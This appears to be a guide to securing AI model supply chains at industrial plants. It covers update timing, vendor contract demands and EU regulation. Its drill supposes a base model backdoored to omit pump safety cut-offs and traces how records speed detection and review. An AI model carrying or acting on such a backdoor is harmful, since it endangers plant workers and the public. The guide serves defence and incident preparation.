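In an office or an online business, a change that passes every automatic check often goes straight into service. In a plant, the automated part of the pipeline should end with an approved package in the registry. An engineer then decides whether and when to install it, because a test machine cannot reproduce everything about the real pumps and tanks. Booth and colleagues suggest considering human approval for security checks above a chosen level of risk, and anything that affects controller code belongs above that level.

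Each change also requires new tests. Booth and colleagues recommend testing when a developer retrains a model or adds new data sources, but the plant also has to retest after a change to the template, inference server or hardware. Its full set of acceptance tests takes 42 hours to run, and engineers then have to read the failures. Weekly releases would leave the plant little time for other work, so the vendor should group improvements into one or two releases a year and issue urgent security fixes separately.

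In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and said the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. This makes infrequent updates harder to justify. A plant can monitor its AI systems continuously, but it cannot continuously update equipment that it stops only once a year.

Software makers and researchers recorded well over 40,000 new security flaws in 2025, more than 100 a day, and vLLM alone had several serious ones in 2026. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws.

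No plant can assess more than 100 new flaws a day by hand. Its software bills of materials narrow the list to flaws in programs it runs. For each of these, the plant can check whether an attacker could reach the flaw and whether anyone is already exploiting it. Often it can block access to the flaw at once by turning off an unused feature or adding a firewall rule, then install the fix later. The low overall share of flaws that are exploited is a poor guide to the risk from any single flaw, so the plant should not wait for a reported attack before dealing with a serious flaw that an attacker can reach.

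The plant can also update some systems between yearly stops. If fixes appear at random times, each one waits six months on average for a yearly update, but only about two weeks for a monthly one. Controllers may have to wait for the stop, but the assistant's server doesn't because no equipment depends on it. The plant can test a fix on the spare machine and install it the same month if the vendor supports the new combination.

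### A drill for a compromised base model

The division of work in an AI incident is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people about incidents in what NIST calls "super intelligence" systems. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. The vendor and the chemical plant can settle their own division of work by rehearsing an incident together.

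Suppose a researcher announces one Monday that base weights `a40b…` contain a backdoor that leaves safety cut-offs out of pump code. Of the vendor's 60 customers, 22 use a product built on these weights, including the chemical plant, which installed the assistant seven months ago.

The vendor acts first, searching its registry for `a40b…` and confirming that it used the model. It then searches its AIBOMs for releases that contain the file. This finds the assistant but misses another product, a quantized version for operator panels, because its weights have a different digest, `f216…`. The provenance statement for the quantized version lists `a40b…` as an input, so the vendor has to search again for each new digest until no more turn up.

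An AIBOM lists what is in a product but not who has installed it, so the vendor also needs a delivery record with the root digest of the package it sent to each site. The vendor calls the 22 plants and sends them a signed notice with the affected root digests.

The chemical plant compares the notice with its own inventory. In its performance goals, quoted in NAESB's *CISA Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPG) 2.0 Excerpts*, CISA says that organisations with OT should track checksums, signatures or similar identifiers for the software their vendors supply. The plant finds a match, stops the assistant and checks the log, which lists 140 controller programs that the assistant wrote. Without the log, engineers would have to check all 900 programs changed in those seven months.

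The times below are assumptions, in working hours. For the last step, four engineers each spend 20 minutes on a program.

| Step | Who acts | Record used | With records | Without records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm use of the base model | vendor | registry digests | 10 min | 8 h |
| Find every product made from it | vendor | AIBOMs, provenance statements | 30 min | 40 h |
| Find the sites | vendor | delivery record | 20 min | 16 h |
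| Warn the sites | vendor | list of security contacts | 2 h | 2 h |
| Find the installed copy | plant | inventory of root digests | 10 min | 8 h |
| Decide to stop, and stop | plant | rule agreed in advance | 20 min | 4 h |
| List the suspect programs | plant | assistant's log | 30 min | 16 h |
| Review and retest them | plant | earlier versions, acceptance tests | 11 h 40 min | 75 h |
| **Total** | | | **15 h 40 min** | **169 h** |

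With the records, the assistant stops three and a half hours after the announcement, and the whole job takes about two working days. Without them, the assistant keeps writing code for almost ten working days, and the review ends after about 21 working days.

A vendor with poor records could shorten the delay by warning all 60 customers as soon as it confirmed that it used the model. The plant would then stop the assistant after about three days, but 38 other plants would receive a warning they didn't need. Unneeded warnings are acceptable for a code assistant, but needlessly stopping a model that balances loads does more harm. A quick warning also wouldn't shorten the review, where the plant's own log saves more time than all of the vendor's records combined.

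The engineers should begin with the pump programs running in controllers, because those could cause harm immediately. They should then work through the rest of the 140, since the backdoor may have effects the researcher hasn't found.

Booth and colleagues recommend setting rules in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. Here, the earlier version may not help because it may use the same base weights. The plant should check the old release's AIBOM before reinstalling it. If every release is affected, the vendor needs a different base model and a new adapter for it. Training the adapter and repeating the acceptance tests might take a few days, but choosing and checking another base model could take weeks.

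The vendor and the plant can rehearse most of this in a morning by picking the digest of an old base model and timing each step until they have the list of suspect programs. The vendor should choose a model that it has also released in quantized form, because a simple digest search would miss the quantized copy.

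## What buyers should demand from vendors

In the drill, the chemical plant finishes its review in two days because the vendor kept good records and warned the plant quickly. The plant can count on those records and warnings only if the contract requires them. The best time to ask for these terms is before signing it, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### What nine security agencies tell plants to ask for

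In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and eight other agencies told owners of industrial equipment to make seven demands of their vendors:

- explicit details of the product's AI features, written into the contract
- a software bill of materials and an explanation of how AI is built into the product
- the supply chain of the models, including where they run
- notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
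- limits on how the vendor uses the plant's data
- operation on site, or at least without constant internet access
- conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control

Buyers should also demand notice of faults that no attacker caused, which ordinary security notices don't cover. If a vendor discovers that its assistant sometimes leaves out a pump's dry-running cut-off, it should tell the plant, even if the cause was poor training.

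Limits on data use matter because a plant's engineering files stay useful to an attacker for years. The agencies give network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information as examples. Sensor readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies never mention signatures, digests or provenance records in the document's 25 pages. They tell owners to ask where a model came from but give them no way to check the answer. A vendor could meet all seven demands honestly and still deliver a package that someone had altered in transit. The agencies also set no deadline for notices, so the contract has to set one.

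### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will soon require vendors to provide some of this to plants in Europe. The Act covers hardware and software whose normal use includes a connection to a device or network, so it covers an assistant on an isolated server that is connected to the engineers' workstations. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which in the running example is the vendor. A producer that gives away a base model as free and open-source software generally isn't placing it on the market, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so the vendor is responsible for the complete product.

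| From | What the vendor must do | What the plant still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents to the authorities, and inform affected users | a fixed deadline for informing users |
| 11 December 2027 | take due care that components from others, including free ones, do not weaken the product | a right to see the results |
| 11 December 2027 | draw up a software bill of materials | a right to a copy |
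| 11 December 2027 | handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter | support for the whole life of old equipment |
| 11 December 2027 | supply security updates free of charge, and separately from new features where technically feasible | freedom from retesting |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, vendors must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. This duty covers only severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) reports that a published attack method doesn't count as exploitation if nobody has seen it in use. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it described the worst vLLM flaw of 2026, so a vendor with the same information might have had nothing to report.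 A vendor would probably not have to report a badly trained model that leaves out a cut-off either.

The reporting duty applies no matter when the vendor first sold the product, and it continues after support ends, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. This helps plants with equipment whose support contract has ended.

The vendor will have a bill of materials but decides whether customers may see it. The bill need only cover top-level dependencies, so it might list the inference server without the packages that the server relies on. The act defines software as computer code, and it is unclear whether that includes a file of learned weights, so the plant should ask the vendor to name the base model.

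The act's main duties apply to products first placed on the market from 11 December 2027, or substantially modified after that date. Orrick explains that downloaded software counts as placed on the market when the vendor first supplies that version, and later downloads of the same version don't change that date. A plant that downloads the assistant in March 2028 could therefore receive a version from 2027 that the main duties don't cover. To avoid this gap, the plant can ask for a version that the vendor has assessed under the act, or write the same duties into the contract.

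The other rule lets a vendor stop fixing an old version if customers can move to the latest one for free and without extra hardware or software costs. SCHUTZWERK notes that new hardware counts as an extra cost but ordinary testing does not. For the chemical plant, testing is the main expense, because each new version of the assistant needs the full set of acceptance tests. The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep fixing the installed version for at least 18 months after releasing a new one, so that the plant always has a yearly shutdown in which to switch.

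Other parts of the act suit a plant well. At the time of purchase, the vendor must state the month and year when support ends. It must keep each security update available for at least ten years. It must also explain how to turn off automatic updates, and a plant should turn them off on the first day.

A CE mark on the assistant will be weaker evidence than a buyer might expect. A programming assistant doesn't seem to match any category on the act's lists of important and critical products, so the vendor can assess its own product and declare it compliant. As of 27 July 2026, no officially cited standard gave vendors a presumption of compliance either, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The plant should ask for the risk assessment behind the declaration, or at least the pages about the model.

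### The AI Act, industrial standards and US federal rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks, including poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. The EU postponed this duty in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products already covered by EU product law. The National Law Review lists AI in critical infrastructure among the stand-alone systems.

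The AI Act's high-risk category includes safety components in services such as water and electricity supply. A model that stops pumps at a waterworks to prevent an accident could fall under it, but a coding assistant whose output an engineer reviews probably would not. If a product is high-risk, the vendor can use the product's compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The plant can then ask for a single declaration that covers both.

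IEC 62443-4-1 requires vendors to provide a way to verify the integrity of a product's scripts, programs and other important files. A certified vendor may never have considered whether this requirement covers a model, so the plant should ask for written confirmation that the weights, adapter and chat template count as important files. If an integrator installs and maintains the assistant, IEC 62443-2-4 sets the security requirements for the integrator's work.

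CISA lists ETSI TS 104 223 among the leading technical standards for AI security. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has since made it a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard requires developers to publish digests of the model components they pass on, which fills part of the gap in the agencies' own list. The agencies also warn that international AI standards are written mostly for office systems, so a vendor that meets this one may still have no plan for a plant without internet access.

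In a January 2026 memo, the White House budget office withdrew its requirement that software suppliers sign a common security form and let each federal agency decide what evidence it needs. A separate memo from April 2025 directs agencies to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Neither memo binds private plants, but the wording on training data is worth copying into their vendor contracts.

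### Twelve demands, with evidence and tests

The table combines the agencies' list with the records the plant needs to check a model and respond to an incident. It ranks the demands for a small buyer with little leverage.

| Rank | Demand | Evidence to ask for | How the plant tests it | What to accept if the vendor can't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A way to switch the AI off | manual page, and a clause that gives the plant control | switch it off, restart, install an update, then write a program by hand | a separate AI server that the plant can unplug |
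| 2 | A signed package | signature, signer's identity and root digest | verify it, then change one file in a copy and confirm that the check fails | a list of digests sent by a separate route, which the plant then signs |
| 3 | Notice of security flaws and unsafe behaviour | named contact and a deadline in hours | hold a practice notice once a year | public notices, which the plant checks every month |
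| 4 | The identity of the base model | name, revision, digest and download source | compare the digest with the producer's | yes-or-no answers about particular digests |
| 5 | Operation without internet access | list of all outside connections | disconnect a test server and set its clock forward a year | a server on the business network with no route to the controllers |
| 6 | Limits on data use | policy on storage, access, deletion and training | record network traffic during a trial | send only edited or invented programs |
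| 7 | Long support, with fixes for the installed version | end date, and the last two security updates | check whether those updates also changed the weights | a shorter contract and the right to keep using an archived copy |
| 8 | Details of the AI features | list of what each feature can read, change and start | watch project files and network traffic during a trial | give the whole product as few permissions as possible |
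| 9 | Safety test results | signed results tied to the root digest | repeat 20 of the vendor's tests, then run the plant's own | a trial period with a refund |
| 10 | A bill of materials | CycloneDX or SPDX file | compare its digests with the delivered files and look for five installed packages | a promise to search it within a day of a request |
| 11 | Provenance of the fine-tuning | signed statement with the digests of all inputs | follow the digests back to the base model | a description of the data sources, signed by a named manager |
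| 12 | Audit rights | contract clause and the latest independent report | ask for the evidence behind two of its findings | a summary by the independent auditor |

Recording network traffic shows whether the assistant sends data to the vendor, but the plant can't see what the vendor does with it afterwards. A promise not to train on the plant's programs therefore depends mostly on the contract and on what the vendor would lose by breaking it.

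### What a small buyer should ask for first

The ranking favours demands that would prevent a lot of harm, are easy for the vendor to meet and can be checked by the plant itself. An off switch ranks first because it helps whatever has gone wrong with the model. The vendor might need an afternoon to sign the package and name the base model, and can give every customer the same answer. The plant would learn more from the provenance of the fine-tuning than from a signature, but provenance ranks low because a small plant can check little of it and has no power to change how a vendor trains its models.

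The order of these demands depends on the product. A cloud assistant receives the plant's programs, so buyers should put data use near the top. For a model that balances loads between pumps, the plant should test the off switch together with the conventional fallback.

If the plant can add only one page to the vendor's standard contract, it should use that page for the first five demands. It should word the demand about notices carefully, because the law leaves the most open there. That demand could read, "The vendor will phone the plant's named contact within 24 hours of learning that the assistant may omit or weaken a safety function, whether or not an attacker was involved."

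A small buyer can get further by asking for things that already exist. From December 2027 a vendor selling new products in the EU will need a bill of materials, so giving the buyer a copy takes almost no extra work. Several customers can also send a joint list of requests, perhaps through a user group, so that the vendor does not have to answer each one separately. The buyer can hold back the last 10% of the price until the signature check and the off-switch test succeed.

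A plant can also let vendors improve gradually. CoSAI (2025) suggests asking what level of signing support suppliers offer, and its three maturity levels can serve as a timetable. The plant could require a signature on the package now, a link to the base model's signature at the next release, and signed test results when the contract comes up for renewal.

The plant should reject an on-site product if the vendor refuses to provide digests in any form or to let the plant switch the AI off. For most of the other demands, the fallback in the table gives reasonable protection.

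### When the model stays in the vendor's cloud

Some AI tools, such as Siemens's assistant for TIA Portal, process requests in the vendor's cloud. The plant's staff then have no model files to scan, hash or archive, and the vendor can replace the model without them noticing.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers only some cloud software. An assistant that engineers use only through a web browser may count as a service outside the act. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that other laws already cover such services, notably NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important organisations and digital services. If the vendor installs a program at the plant and one of its functions needs the vendor's own cloud software, the act treats that cloud software as part of the product.

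The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) uses an industrial robot as an example. The robot sends camera images to a cloud service, which locates a part and sends back commands to pick it up. The service belongs to the product because the manufacturer wrote it and the robot can't pick up parts without it. The rented computers that run the service don't belong to the product, but the manufacturer has to consider the risks they bring.

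The plant has less protection when the vendor's program calls a general-purpose model that another company runs. The draft treats that model much like a bought-in component, so the vendor must assess its risks and take due care. But even a major change to the model would not count as a substantial modification of the vendor's product, so the vendor would not have to repeat its conformity assessment. The European Commission only encourages vendors to make sure their cloud suppliers tell them about changes. Unless the contract prevents it, a plant could therefore get an assistant with a completely different model under the same product name and CE mark.

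| Control the plant loses | What can replace it | What remains weak |
|---|---|---|
| Digest and signature checks | a fixed model version named in the contract | the plant can't confirm which weights answered |
| Scanning the package | independent report on how the vendor checks its models | it describes the vendor's practice on the day of the audit |
| Testing before an update | advance notice, with the old and new versions both available | small changes may go unannounced |
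| An archived copy | minimum service period and a plan for working without the assistant | the service can still fail suddenly |
| An isolated server | edited inputs and one narrow, monitored connection | programs still leave the plant |
| Monitoring the server | vendor's logs, plus the plant's own record of requests and answers | the vendor controls its own logs |
| The plant's own hardware attestation | attestation reports from the vendor's protected machines | they show what software ran, not whether it writes safe code |

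#### Version pinning and change notices

Version pinning means that the vendor answers the plant's requests with the same version of the model until an agreed date. The contract has to define a new version as any change to the weights, their numerical precision, the adapter, the chat template, the hidden instructions or the filters.

The notice period should give the plant time to run its acceptance tests and examine any failures, which might take two weeks or more. If the results are bad, the vendor also needs time to respond. Sixty days seems a reasonable minimum, with the old version available throughout. The vendor may refuse to keep an old model running for years because of the cost, but two months after each change is a modest request.

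The plant can look for unannounced changes to the assistant by repeating its 200 programming tasks every week, which takes about 100 minutes at 30 seconds per task. Suppose the assistant fails 12 of them on average, and the plant raises an alarm at 19 or more failures. If each result varies independently, the plant can expect about two false alarms a year. If a new model fails 12% of tasks instead of 6%, each weekly run has about an 89% chance of raising the alarm. A smaller change could go unnoticed for months, and so could a backdoor that none of the tasks trigger.

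#### Audits and suppliers behind the vendor

CISA advises owners to add security clauses to cloud contracts, covering responsibilities for AI security, data protection, access, incident response and audits. For a small plant, the right to an independent report each year and to answers after an incident is more useful than the right to inspect the vendor's data centre, which has little practical value. Those answers should include which model version wrote each program and who could change it.

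A vendor that rents its model from another company can reliably promise the plant only what that company has promised the vendor. The plant should therefore ask to see the version and notice terms in the vendor's supply contract, with the prices blacked out. If the supplier gives the vendor only 30 days' notice, the plant can't rely on the vendor's promise of 60.

The vendor may offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security. Under the European Commission's draft, this counts as useful evidence when a manufacturer checks a cloud supplier. The certificate covers how the vendor protects its systems, so the plant still needs its own evidence about the code the model writes.

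These replacements protect the plant less than holding the files would. For code that affects safety functions, the plant should prefer a model that runs on site if one does the job well enough. It can still use a cloud assistant for drafts, documentation and screen layouts, where an unannounced change would do less harm.

### Vendors' objections

#### "That is a trade secret"

Vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping their training data secret, and the chemical plant might object if the vendor showed the plant's programs to other customers. Most of the demands don't require disclosing either, because digests and signatures don't reveal a file's contents.

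Getting a vendor to name the base model is harder. The vendor may fear that customers will refuse to pay much for an assistant once they learn that it is a free model with a small adapter. It may also argue that attackers could use the name to look for known weaknesses. The vendor can disclose the name under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses, it can agree to answer within a day whether any of its products contains a model file with a particular digest or anything derived from that file. That answer is enough for the plant to act when somebody reports a compromised base model, though the plant has to trust the vendor to answer honestly.

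The act partly supports the vendor here, since it gives customers no right to see the bill of materials. But market surveillance authorities can demand the list when they need it to check compliance, so the vendor can't claim that it doesn't exist.

#### "It costs too much"

Some demands are expensive for the vendor, especially keeping old cloud models running and fixing several versions at once, but the records cost much less. If preparing the signature, bill of materials, provenance statement and test results takes ten working days per release at €800 a day, the total is €8,000, or about €133 per customer for a vendor with 60 customers.

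The time a vendor spends on audits adds up faster. If each of its 60 customers spent two days a year at its offices, the vendor would have to host 120 days of audits. One independent audit that all the customers can read makes more sense, which is partly why individual audit rights come last in the table.

Where the Cyber Resilience Act applies, cost is also a poor legal argument. In its final guidance, the Commission tells manufacturers to judge risks by whether the product reaches an appropriate level of security, and Orrick reports that cost and commercial strategy are not valid grounds for leaving a risk untreated. The guidance isn't binding, and a vendor can still choose among suitable measures. The act doesn't explicitly require signed models, so a plant that wants them should require them in the contract.

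#### "Your network is isolated, so you don't need this"

Network isolation reduces the risk, and a vendor may reasonably take it into account. But SCHUTZWERK points out that a note telling customers to use a product only in trusted networks can't replace authentication on the product's control interface. Isolation also doesn't protect against a package that was already bad when the technician brought it in, or against an assistant that writes unsafe code.

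#### "The cloud provider is already regulated"

A plant that uses an engineering assistant needs contract terms covering model versions and notice of changes, whichever law applies to the provider. A provider can run a secure data centre and still replace a model with one that handles pump code worse. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Cyber Resilience Act should explicitly exclude general-purpose cloud services because NIS2 usually covers them already. This argument has some force, since two sets of rules for the same servers could duplicate work, but the plant would need the same terms either way.

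#### "Nobody reads the paperwork"

The strongest objection is that buyers often don't check what vendors send them. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers rarely check even a model's digest, and a 40-page security questionnaire probably gets no more scrutiny. A long list of demands can also do harm if the plant uses up its bargaining power on documents it won't read.

The plant can avoid this by deciding who will use each record, and when, before asking for it. The technician checks the signature at every installation. The security team searches the bill of materials when someone announces a flaw, and an automatic gate can check that the test results exist and match the package. The records in the drill were worth keeping even though nobody had looked at most of them until that Monday. If the plant can't name a user for a record, it should drop the demand and press harder for one of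 the first five.
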